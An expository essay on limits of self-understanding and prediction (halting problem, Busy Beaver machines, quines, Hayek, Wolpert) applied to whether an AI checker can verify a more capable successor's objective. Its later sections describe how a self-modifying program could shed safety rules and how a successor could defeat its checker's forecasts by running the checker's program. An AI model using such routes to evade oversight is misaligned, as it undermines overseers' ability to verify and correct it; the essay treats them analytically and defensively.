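# Can a mind fully understand itself or a more capable successor?

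## What it means to understand a system fully

Logicians and computer scientists have given much of its present form to the philosophical question of whether a mind can fully understand itself or a more capable mind. One familiar argument is that a system's complete model of itself would have to fit inside that system. Another comes from the theory of computation. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who held that the idea of fathoming even one's own self "quickly leads to absurdities and paradoxes" and that this is the crux of Alan Turing's work on computation.

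In artificial intelligence the question is practical because a human developer or an AI system has to decide whether to build or trust a successor, a new or modified system that may be more capable than whoever judges it. Some writers conclude that if full understanding is out of reach, nobody can check the successor's objective, meaning what its behaviour reliably steers towards, as distinct from what else it knows or can do. Whether that follows depends on what "fully understand" means, and people use the phrase in at least five ways.

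### A must approve B

Suppose that an AI system, A, must decide whether to approve another system, B, before anyone uses B. Both are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers (called parameters, or weights) that a training process has adjusted. A has a hundred billion parameters and B has a trillion. A is the checker, the party that decides whether a claim about another system is true. Here the claim is that B steers towards what its developers asked for, and not towards something else that looked the same during training. A may read B's files, run B as often as it likes and inspect B's memory while B runs.

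B's program is its code together with its trillion weights, and it stays the same from one conversation to the next. B's state at a given moment is the text it has received and written so far, together with all the numbers in its memory. A complete description of B is a text from which an engineer could rebuild the program exactly. At two bytes a weight, this description takes up about two terabytes and fits on an ordinary disk, but no disk could hold a list of all the states B might pass through.

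The same distinction holds for Turing machines, the simplest computers that theorists study. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, a handful of internal modes, and a table that fixes, for each mode and each symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move and which mode to enter next. The table is the program. The state is the current mode, the position of the head and everything on the tape. (The technical literature calls the modes "states" and the full condition a "configuration".) *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) prints one such table with five modes and two symbols. It has ten entries, one of them blank, and the machine stops when it reaches the blank entry. Started on a tape of zeros, it stops after 47,176,870 steps, so a program of ten entries passes through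 some 47 million states.

### Five kinds of understanding

A could have any of the following with respect to B, whether B is another system, a copy of A, or A itself.

- Description: A holds a complete description of B.
- Simulation: A can work through a run of B step by step and get each next state right.
- Prediction: A can find out what B will do in less time than B takes to do it.
- Decision: A can settle whether B has some property on every input, including inputs that nobody will ever try.
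- Explanation: A can give an account of B at a coarser level that leaves out most of the detail. Such an account is an abstraction: it merges many detailed states into one and still supports correct conclusions about some question.

The properties that matter under "decision" are semantic, meaning they concern what a program does rather than how its text is written. For example, never revealing a password is a semantic property, and reading the program's text may not be enough to establish it, whereas anyone can confirm that the text has more than a thousand lines by counting them.

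### Known text, unknown behaviour

The Collatz program takes a positive whole number and stops if it is 1. Otherwise it halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats with the result. Starting from 6, it passes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. The Collatz conjecture, which dates from 1937, is that the program stops for every starting number. A child can remember the whole program and simulate it on any small number, but nobody can decide whether it has the semantic property "stops on every input". Angeltveit (2026), in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture*, reports that computers have confirmed the conjecture for every number below 2^71, and offers a method that might raise the limit to 2^77 for similar effort, but judges a proof to be out of reach with current techniques. There are partial results. ProofAtlas,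 a site for machine-checked mathematics, lists a September 2026 manuscript with the result that at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, though its review is still open. In a December 2026 Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that the full conjecture is perhaps the hardest open problem that is simple to explain.

A program can be hard to understand fully even without the infinitely many possible inputs of the Collatz program. The machine called Antihydra has only six modes, a table of twelve entries, and no input beyond a tape of zeros, yet nobody knows whether it ever stops. Blanchard and colleagues give an equivalent rule that starts from 8. If the number is even, the rule multiplies it by 3/2; if it is odd, the rule triples it, subtracts 1 and halves the result. The run begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. Antihydra stops if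 and only if, at some point in the run, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

The rule is already an explanation in the sense above, because it replaces millions of head movements with a little arithmetic. It also supports a forecast. Suppose a score goes up by 2 for each even number and down by 1 for each odd one, so that the machine halts if the score falls below zero. Now treat odd and even as fair coin flips, and let q be the chance that the score ever drops one point below its present level. Half the time it drops at once. Otherwise it rises by two and must then lose three points, which has chance q³. So q = 1/2 + q³/2, and the relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Under the coin-flip model, the score would have to lose 1,073,720,885 points for the machine to halt, so Blanchard and colleagues raise q to that power and get a chance of halting of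 about 10 to the power of minus 224 million. This does not prove that the machine runs for ever, because the sequence is not random, and Blanchard and colleagues note that bad probabilistic models can give a 100% chance of halting to machines that provably run for ever.

People can also predict what a system will do without being able to simulate it. The longest-running six-mode machine found so far is known to halt after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of exponents, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. No computer will ever simulate the run, but mathematicians know how it ends because they found a pattern in the machine's behaviour that let them skip ahead. One five-mode machine appears chaotic for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it falls into an endless loop, and a computer-checked proof shows that it never halts.

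We can also settle a question about a program without being able to explain the answer. A program that tests a mathematical claim on one number after another, and stops at the first counterexample, will run forever if the claim is true. Programmers have built a 25-mode machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes is false, and a 744-mode machine that does the same for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The table of the 744-mode machine was available for years while nobody knew whether it would halt. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A day later, after several independently written checkers had accepted the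 proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the machine encodes the hypothesis correctly, it never halts, which running it could not have established. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that attempts to turn the proof into readable prose came to over 250,000 pages, and predicted that mathematicians would accept the result before anybody had fully understood it.

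Seven years earlier, Lillicrap and Kording had described the same gap between having a neural network and understanding it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they observe that a programmer can use fewer than a hundred lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then sets millions of weights. Anyone can read every weight and replay every operation, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt that they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They think a compact description is missing. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a comparably short statement of what makes a Go position good. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) similarly argues that the full sequence of matrices defining a network is not an informative algorithm, and that a much more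 compact description would amount to a strong form of explanation.

Temperature and pressure are enough to predict the behavior of a gas accurately, even though no one can write down the condition of every atom in it. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains or large neural networks have a similarly compact description. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas every cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Lillicrap and Kording also argue that a compact model cannot perform well in a domain whose content can't be compressed, such as the many unrelated facts that any adult knows about balloons. If they are right, A will never find a short text that does everything B does. A short text might still answer a particular question about B, just as temperature determines which way heat will flow without specifying where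 any atom is.

### The halting problem

The unknown behaviours discussed so far could all be due to insufficient cleverness, but some others are not. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. It is undecidable, which means that no program that always halts can answer it correctly in every case. The proof is a short argument by contradiction.

1. Suppose there were such a program, H. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H always stops and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs for ever".
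2. Use H to build a new program, D, whose input is the text of some program p. D first runs H to find out whether p would halt when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Run D on the text of D. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops for ever, so H was wrong. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops, and H was wrong again.
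4. H was supposed never to be wrong, so there is no H.

Step 2 uses a diagonal argument, a proof that builds an object designed to do the opposite of whatever result a given predictor or test gives for it. The name comes from a table that lists all programs down the side and their texts along the top, with each cell marking whether that program halts on that text. D reverses every entry on the diagonal, so D's own row would have to differ from every row in the table, including itself. Hamkins and Nenu show that the argument does not appear in Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit for it, although a closely related result does. They find the familiar version in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

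The proof, and everything built on it, depends on three premises. H must be right about every program, because the proof shows only that H fails on D. D must be able to contain H and run it on D's own text. And there must be no time limit on halting. As Chaitin points out in *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, one can learn whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year.

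It also follows that no individual program is undecidable. For any one program and input, either "halts" or "runs for ever" is correct, so some trivial program prints the correct answer, even if nobody knows which program that is. Because no universal decider exists, the collaboration behind the five-mode result wrote many partial ones, each of which works for a large family of machines. It settled 181,385,789 machines, with separate proofs for 13 that the deciders could not handle. Rice's theorem extends undecidability from halting to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. Here too, the question is decidable for any individual program.

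There is also a limit on what we can prove about a system. A formal theory is a list of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check whether a given text is a proof in it. Nearly all of ordinary mathematics fits into one such theory, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). One 748-state Turing machine searches through the proofs of ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. A proof would require a stronger theory, whose own consistency we would have to take on trust.

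### Which kind of understanding A needs

A already has the description, which takes only a disk to store. Simulating B is nearly as easy if A may use a computer at least as large as the one B runs on, but it only covers the inputs that A tries. If B reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^4699 possible inputs a thousand units long. Chaitin's advice would be sound in principle but useless in practice, and A is like someone who has checked the Collatz program up to some large number.

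A has to find out what objective B pursues, and that doesn't seem to require predicting B's next sentence. Deciding whether B has a given property seems closer to what A needs, because a claim about B's objective is a claim about what B would do across situations that no test has covered. The halting problem rules out a method that decides such questions for every program, but it doesn't rule out A deciding them for B. Somebody built B for a purpose and could perhaps have built it to be easier to judge.

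But the successes with Turing machines depended on tiny programs and exact claims, and A has neither to work with. Those programs had ten table entries, while B has a trillion weights. The Riemann verification started from a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and the five-mode proof rests on a 121-line file that defines what the proof is about. Nobody has a comparable statement of "B steers towards what its developers asked for". A might have to settle for an explanation, meaning an abstraction of B that is good enough for that one question, along with some evidence that the abstraction leaves out nothing relevant to the question.

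Anyone who argues that no AI can vouch for a more capable successor therefore has to answer two separate questions. The first is what is impossible, for which checker and under which assumptions. The second is whether A needs the impossible thing to check B's objective. A proof that settles the first may be irrelevant to the second.

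## The view that no mind can hold a complete model of itself

The most familiar reason for doubting that a mind could fully understand itself is that a complete model of a mind seems to need as much room as the mind has. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, repeats a quip from about 1938 that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them.

### Hayek's classifying machine

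In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove this view. He saw the brain as an apparatus for classifying, in which a nerve impulse amounts to a sensation of red, for example, because of the other impulses it sets off. On his account, to explain something is to build a model of it by classifying many elements together. Hayek claimed that any such apparatus must be more complex than the things it classifies. If so, no mind can fully explain a mind as complex as itself, and no human brain can fully explain its own workings.

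Hayek had a practical reason to want this result. If the brain cannot reduce its own thoughts to physics, economists may go on explaining what people do by what they believe and want. According to Lewis (2017), in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, Hayek first used the argument in a 1943 essay against behaviourists and philosophers who hoped to replace all talk of beliefs and purposes with talk of physical events.

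In his proof, Hayek measures an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and the apparatus's complexity by the number of different kinds of object it has to tell apart. If objects differ in ten yes-or-no respects, any one object has at most ten properties, but the apparatus needs a different response to each of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. Hayek also gives the example of an adding machine whose display stops at 999,999,999. It can reach that total alone by adding 500 million different pairs of numbers, so it can perform far more operations than it can count.

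But Hayek's figures compare the number of parts in the object with the number of possible conditions of the apparatus. An apparatus with ten detectors, one for each property, can already respond in 1,024 ways, so the apparatus and the object each have ten parts and 1,024 possible conditions. The adding machine can't display the number of sums it can do, but its blueprint might fit on a few sheets of paper. Hayek adds, correctly, that a model has to cover how each element would behave in many situations besides the present one, but a rule can cover many cases without listing them. The Collatz rule, for example, can be stated in one sentence and applies to every whole number.

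Part of the argument holds. A device with ten two-way switches has 1,024 possible settings, and it takes ten switches to record which of them the device is in. The device therefore cannot record its whole present setting and have a switch left over for anything else. This limits what a system can know of its own state, but not what it can know of its own program. The physicist Thomas Breuer later proved a similar theorem about measurement.

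Hayek also made two arguments that do not depend on counting. The first is that each mental event gets its character from its relations with all the others, so nobody could explain a single thought in physical terms without explaining the whole mind. The second is that a mind explaining its own knowledge would have to know more than it knows, because it would need both that knowledge and an account of what produced it. Hayek calls this a logical contradiction, but it is one only if the explanation has to cover everything the mind knows at that moment. A mind can explain today what it believed yesterday without contradiction. Marsh notes that Hayek came to see his limit as a general case of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

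Hayek's limit also allows a good deal of understanding. He distinguished a detailed explanation from what he called an "explanation of the principle". We can know how a clock works without knowing where its hands will be at a given moment, and we can know how waves form without being able to predict the shape of the next one. He thought we could understand the brain in this way. He also thought a more complex brain might explain ours in detail, though not itself, and that people might build a machine that reproduces a brain and predicts what it does.

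On Hayek's view, system B from the previous section could explain system A in detail, but A could understand only the principle on which B works. His argument leaves open whether B's objective is part of that principle, like the constant speed of a clock's hands, or a detail, like the shape of a wave.

### The model of the model

Yampolskiy (2015) makes a similar argument about computers in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He holds that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the results. Adding a disk doesn't help, because any disk the system can write to becomes part of the system and must be modeled too. The model is also part of the system, so a complete model must include a model of the model, and so on without end.

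Yampolskiy also suggests that a system could begin with a full understanding of itself and lose it. Each improvement makes the system more complex, and the intelligence needed to understand it may grow faster than the intelligence it has. He measures neither rate, so this is only a possibility. He calls the general difficulty the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

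Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, state the regress as a theorem. They define an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and has a predictive model of it that is simpler than the process itself. They assume that an agent has limited computing resources, that every process uses at least some minimum amount of them, that information takes time to travel, and that awareness of a process can lag only so far behind it. They also assume that awareness can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each watching process to the process it watches.

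The argument starts from the claim that no process can be aware of itself. The awareness would be part of the process, so the process would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end, which would take infinite resources. The argument then concludes that every agent contains some process it is unaware of. In a diagram of the agent's processes, an arrow runs from each process to any process it is aware of. The diagram is finite because the agent's resources are limited. If some process has no arrow pointing at it, nothing in the agent is aware of it. If every process has an arrow pointing at it, a connected group of processes can be counted as one big process, and the agent is unaware of that one because no process can be aware of itself.

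Brcic and Yampolskiy list this as a proof sketch, and its weak point is the claim about self-awareness. A model simpler than its object leaves things out, and the modelling could be one of them. The program that lists everything running on a computer also lists itself, with its own memory use, in one line. The case in which every process has a watcher is also odd, because in a finite diagram it requires some processes to watch each other in a loop. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether such loops are possible. If they are, an agent may be aware of every one of its processes and miss only the group as a whole. If they aren't, the theorem amounts to saying that there is always a last watcher that nothing watches.

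### A program that prints its own text

Yampolskiy's regress depends on the idea that a system containing its own description must also contain a separate description of that description. A standard counterexample in programming is the quine, a program that prints its own text exactly without reading it from a file.

A program can't print its own full text just by quoting that text in a print command, because the command adds characters that also need to be printed. In Python, the line `print("hello")` is 14 characters long and prints five. Printing that whole line takes `print('print("hello")')`, which is 23 characters long and prints 14. Each new wrapper adds at least nine characters, so the output is always at least nine characters shorter than the program.

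An English instruction shows how a text can fully specify itself: *Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the same sentence. A Python program can do the same in three steps.

1. Write a template for the whole program, with a gap where the stored text will go: `s = %r; print(s %% s)`. Here `%r` marks a gap for a piece of text in quotation marks, and `%%` stands for a single per cent sign.
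2. Store the template under the name s, by writing `s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'`.
3. Add an instruction to print the template with its gap filled by the template itself: `print(s % s)`.

The result is one line:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

When a computer runs this line, it prints `s = `, then the template in quotation marks, then `; print(s % s)`, which together reproduce the line. The program is 41 characters long and the stored template is 21. The template has a gap where a smaller template would otherwise go. The program uses the template twice, once as instructions for what to print and once as data to put in the gap. Because the program can copy the description, it doesn't need a description of the description, so the regress ends after one step.

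The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can do anything with its own text that it could do with some other text. Let f be any procedure that takes a program's text and always finishes, producing the text of a program. Then there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. In symbols, φ_e ≃ φ_f(e), where φ_e is the function that e computes and ≃ means that both sides give the same output for every input. If f turns a text x into a program that prints x, then e prints its own text, which makes it a quine. If f turns x into a program that counts the characters in x, then e reports its own length.

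The proof of this result, Kleene's second recursion theorem, is short.

1. For any program text u, let d(u) be the text of a program that runs u on u's own text, treats the output as a new program, and runs that.
2. Let v be a program that takes any u and computes f(d(u)).
3. Let e be d(v).
4. Running e means running v on v's own text, which produces f(d(v)), and then running the result. But d(v) is e, so running e comes to the same thing as running f(e).

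In step 4, v is both the program that runs and the text it takes as input, just as the quine's template is both instructions and data. Running a program on its own text leads to a contradiction in the halting proof, but here it produces a working program.

### Von Neumann's tape

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he was interested in why machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, whereas living things have descendants as complex as they are, or more so. He imagined an automaton floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of loose parts. It has a constructor, which can build any machine from its description, a copier, which duplicates descriptions without interpreting them, a controller,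 and a tape. The tape carries a description of the other three parts, but not of itself.

The controller has the copier duplicate the tape. It then has the constructor read the description and assemble a new constructor, copier and controller from the loose parts. It attaches the copied tape to the new machine and releases it, and the new machine can reproduce in the same way. As in the quine, the automaton uses its description twice, once by following it and once by copying it, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which could never fit.

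If the machine also has a fourth module with some other function, and the tape describes it, the offspring inherit that module. If a random disturbance changes that part of the tape, they inherit the change too, whereas damage to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum number of parts below which an automaton can produce only something less complex than itself, and above which it can produce something equally or more complex. He had no exact definition of complexity, and the closest he came was "the potentiality to do things".

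This seems to conflict with an argument Yampolskiy also cites, that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program that prints a text without any input is one of the programs that print it, so the shortest one cannot be longer.

But this limit does not apply to a machine that takes in something from outside, such as random changes to a tape or the data developers use to train a neural network. A machine with low algorithmic complexity can also be very capable. A short program could work out perfect play in chess by trying every possible game, then print a second program containing the right move for every position. The second program would have very low algorithmic complexity and would never lose a game that could be saved. Yampolskiy also argues that an agent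 able to produce a more intelligent one must already be as intelligent, because producing the new agent could count as a step in solving whatever the new agent solves. For the two chess programs, that is true only if we ignore how long the first one takes to run.

Von Neumann's automaton, however, can build a successor without understanding it. The constructor follows whatever instructions are on its tape, so it will build a more complex successor as readily as a copy, and it cannot tell whether the new module does anything useful or harmful. His threshold is a condition for building successors, so it does not settle A's problem of whether to trust one.

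### What a self-description is good for

Kleene's theorem shows only that a program can have a complete description of itself. A programmer could easily rewrite the Collatz program to contain its own text, but this would not help anyone determine whether it stops for every starting number.

The program can use the text to simulate itself, but doing so takes extra time. Zhang and colleagues apply Kleene's theorem to a procedure that simulates a given program for at most T steps. This gives a program that simulates itself for at most T steps, which the mathematician Nigel Cutland called "introspection". The limit is needed because the theorem requires a procedure that always finishes. Suppose that each simulated step takes ten real ones, ignoring the startup time. However long the program runs, it has simulated only the first tenth of its run so far. After a million steps, it has simulated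 its first 100,000. By that point in the run, the simulated copy had simulated its own first 10,000 steps, and the copy inside that one its first 1,000. This is again a regress of models, but it ends after six levels, at a copy that has simulated a single step.

How much work it takes a neural network to simulate itself depends on the tools it can use. If a network A has access to a computer that can run a copy of A, simulating itself takes no more computation than running twice. Suppose instead that A has to do the arithmetic in writing. If A has a hundred billion weights and uses each once for every word it produces, it has to write out a hundred billion multiplications to simulate one word. At ten words per multiplication and a hundred words a second, that takes about 300 years. Simulating one word from a network B with ten times as many weights would take about 3,000 years.

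Zhang and colleagues think an AI system needs introspection in Cutland's sense to keep improving itself without human help. They add two stages to the self-simulating program, so that it runs its own text for at most T steps, scores the run, and outputs a modified version of itself, which repeats the process. They prove that any self-contained program able to make every possible change to itself on purpose must have the two-part structure of von Neumann's automaton, a working body and a description of that body. They also conjecture that only a system that starts with this structure can keep improving itself. The proof concerns an idealised program, and the conjecture would be false if a system could keep improving for a long time by changing only some of its parts.

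Zhang and colleagues prove that some series of modifications can turn a program of this kind into any program text, including one that lacks a safety rule the original contained. They therefore recommend enforcing such rules from somewhere the program cannot write to.

They judge current language models on four abilities: forming a model of oneself, using that model to predict one's own behaviour, comparing the predictions with what happens, and changing oneself accordingly. They find pieces of each and call the result "quasi-introspection". Two studies they cite on self-prediction have conflicting results. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first model has some private access to itself. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on their own judgements of grammar and found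 no such advantage after accounting for how similar the models were to one another.

Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations for the shortfall. First, nobody has shown that deployed models can read or control their own weights, which are far too many to fit into the text a model can take in at once. Second, a language model produces each word in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out in that pass. It can get around this by writing out its reasoning, but then it is working on its own words, not its weights. Third, a model that reports being uncertain may only be repeating the way people write about uncertainty.

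As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, none of this follows from Kleene's theorem. Lack of access to the weights looks more like a matter of permission than a limit in principle. They argue that a bare model could reflect on its weights only approximately, because weights are numbers, not symbols, and rounding errors would build up. That may be true of a running network's representation of itself, but the stored weights are a finite string of digits that any computer can copy exactly. If A's developers let it open its own weight file and gave it a computer to run the file on, A would have a complete description of itself and could simulate itself at full speed. It would still face the gap that Lillicrap and Kording described between having a network and understanding it.

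## The view that no agent can fully predict itself

One part of Hayek's argument held up in the previous section: a device with ten switches cannot record the setting of all ten and have a switch left over. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved a general form of this limit, that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change by fixed laws or partly by chance. Other writers have argued that a system also cannot foresee everything it will do, which matters more to anyone who has to judge a successor.

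### An observer inside what it observes

Breuer's theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the observer is part of the system, so the state of the whole system determines the observer's state. Second, the observer knows only what its own state records. Third, the rest of the system can vary while the observer's state stays the same, so at least two states of the whole system contain the same observer state. The observer cannot tell those states apart because its record is the same in each. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) disputes Breuer's conclusions about quantum measurement but treats the classical case as obvious, since the observer has fewer independently variable parts than the whole system.

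A system of three bits, in which the observer is the first two, has eight possible states. The observer has only four possible records, so each record fits two states. For example, the record 01 fits both 010 and 011. The observer could learn the third bit by copying it over the second, but this would erase the second bit's earlier value. It can choose which four cases to distinguish, but it cannot distinguish all eight states.

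The third assumption can fail. If some law makes the third bit always equal to the first, the system has only four possible states, and the observer can tell them all apart. An observer can therefore know the rest of a system completely if a known law determines it from the observer's own state.

Adding more instruments does not help in general. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) describes a toy version of classical mechanics in which an observer measures a particle's position with a pointer, whose unknown momentum disturbs the particle. Another pointer could measure that momentum, but it would add its own unknown momentum, and so on. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin prove a related theorem for a very general model of physical interaction in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024). They point out that the natural remedy, giving a higher-level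 part of the system more powers of observation, fails in principle.

This limit barely affects the checker A, which has to approve or reject the larger network B. The theorem concerns the present state of a system that contains the observer, and B does not contain A. An engineer can pause B, save every number in its memory to disk and let A read the file. The engineer can do the same with A, which then learns the state it was in a moment ago.

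An observer can sometimes predict a system without knowing its full state. If at each step the first two bits of the toy system swap places and the third flips, the record 01 is followed by 10, then 01 again, forever, and the observer doesn't need the third bit to predict this. If instead each bit moves one place to the left and the first goes to the end, the record 01 leads to 10 or 11, depending on the third bit, which the observer can't see. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) uses this distinction, between hidden details that affect predictions and those that don't, to model an agent together with its surroundings. It groups histories that give the same probabilities for everything the agent and its surroundings will do next. This grouping is an abstraction in the sense used here, and an agent that wants to predict itself needs to know only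 which group its history is in.

### A forecast that its subject can hear

In the two-part 1950 article "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even in a deterministic world, a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states. The machine would need a complete, current description of itself, but taking in that description would change the machine and make the description out of date.

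Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, applied a similar thought to human choices in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960). Suppose that a scientist who knows everything about a diner's brain predicts that the diner will order tea. If nobody tells the diner, the forecast may well be right. But telling him changes his brain, so the forecast is then based on a state his brain is no longer in. The scientist could make a different forecast that allows for the diner hearing and believing it. But that forecast is sure to be right only if the diner believes it, so he would not be mistaken to doubt it. MacKay concluded that there is no forecast of the choice that the diner would be right to believe and mistaken to doubt.

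A forecast can be right even if announcing it changes the outcome. Suppose that 80 per cent of drivers would take a certain bridge if they heard no forecast, and that each percentage point in the announced figure lowers that share by 0.6 percentage points. If the radio announces 80 per cent, only 32 per cent take the bridge. If it announces 50 per cent, then 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50 per cent take it, and the forecast is right. A value that the response leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, rejects an earlier informal claim that a prediction cannot account for its subject learning of it. Engineers routinely design controllers that allow for the effects of their own outputs.

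A yes-or-no forecast may have no fixed point. A subject who hears the forecast can act regardless, refuse regardless, do what was forecast, or do the opposite. At least one of the two possible forecasts comes true under each of the first three responses, but neither does under the last. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) identifies the same ingredient in diagonal arguments generally, which need a "switch" that turns every possible value into a different one.

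### Wolpert's theorems

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert replaced these arguments with definitions and proofs. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. A device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X describes the device's configuration in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history. Let Γ be any feature of the world that can take at least two values, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if, for each value γ, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?". In symbols, Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise, for every history u with X(u) = x.

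Wolpert gives a miniature universe with three histories, in which Γ might stand for dry (1) or wet (2) weather.

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Weather Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | yes | dry |
| h2 | 2 | no | dry |
| h3 | 1 | no | wet |

Setup 1 guarantees a correct answer to "Is it dry?", because the device concludes "yes" in h1 and "no" in h3. Setup 2 guarantees a correct answer to "Is it wet?", because it occurs only in h2, where the weather is dry and the conclusion is "no". So this device infers the weather. Wolpert points out that the definition is generous, since a device counts as inferring something even when it is right by accident.

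Even so, for every device there is some feature of the world that it does not infer. The proof is a diagonal argument.

1. Let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y.
2. To infer Y, the device must have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your conclusion 'no'?".
3. The correct answer is "yes" when Y = −1 and "no" when Y = 1. In both cases it equals −Y.
4. The setup would therefore have to guarantee that Y = −Y, which is impossible, because Y is always 1 or −1.

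A computer can be unable to answer a question correctly even when the question doesn't mention the computer. In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces acting on it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, considers a computer inside such a clockwork universe. Let G be all the states of the universe at eleven o'clock in which the computer's display reads "yes", and let H be the states these will become by noon. At ten, the computer is asked whether the universe will be outside H at noon, and its display is read at eleven. If it reads "yes", the universe is in G and will be in H, so the answer is wrong. If it reads "no", the universe will be outside H, so the answer is also wrong.

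Faster hardware does not help, and neither does typing the correct answer into the computer beforehand. If Laplace builds a second machine to answer the question the first could not, the two together form one device, and there is some other question that this device cannot answer. But the question about noon is really a question about the computer's own display at eleven, stated in terms of physics.

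Wolpert proved that two distinguishable devices cannot each infer the other's conclusion. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose two such devices, Alice and Bob, could each infer the other's conclusion. Bob would then have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Alice's answer 'yes'?", and with that setup his answer always matches hers. Alice would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Bob's answer 'no'?", and with that setup her answer is always the opposite of his. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur together, and the two answers would then have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

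If both questions come up together, exactly one of Alice and Bob is right, whatever they answer. But the theorem allows Alice to infer Bob as long as Bob cannot infer Alice. It also doesn't apply where the setup of one device restricts the setup of the other. The two questions may then never come up together, and two such devices can infer each other.

### Agents that do not defy their forecasts

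Wolpert observes that these limits often do not matter, because people usually want a device to infer some particular set of facts, not every function that anyone could define. He proves that for any single feature of the world, there is a possible device that infers it, just as for any single case of the halting problem there is a program that answers it correctly.

The question that A is guaranteed to get wrong is one like "Will your answer to this be 'no'?", and nobody needs A to answer it. It would be a problem, though, if B did the opposite of whatever A forecast. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes how to build such a system. It starts with any procedure meant to predict, by a deadline, what a laboratory control protocol will record. It then uses Kleene's theorem from the previous section to construct a protocol that runs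 the procedure on the protocol's own description, so that the prediction fails. The obstacle comes from this self-reference, not from quantum randomness.

To defeat A in this way, B would need A's program and inputs, enough time to finish running A before acting, and a reason to do the opposite of what A predicts. An ordinary agent meets the last condition only by design or by coincidence. For example, a chess program that can forecast its own next move plays that move. B's developers can also keep B from reading A's forecasts, which prevents B from meeting the first two conditions as long as it can't reconstruct A. This defence is weaker if B is a descendant of A, since B may know a good deal about how A reasons.

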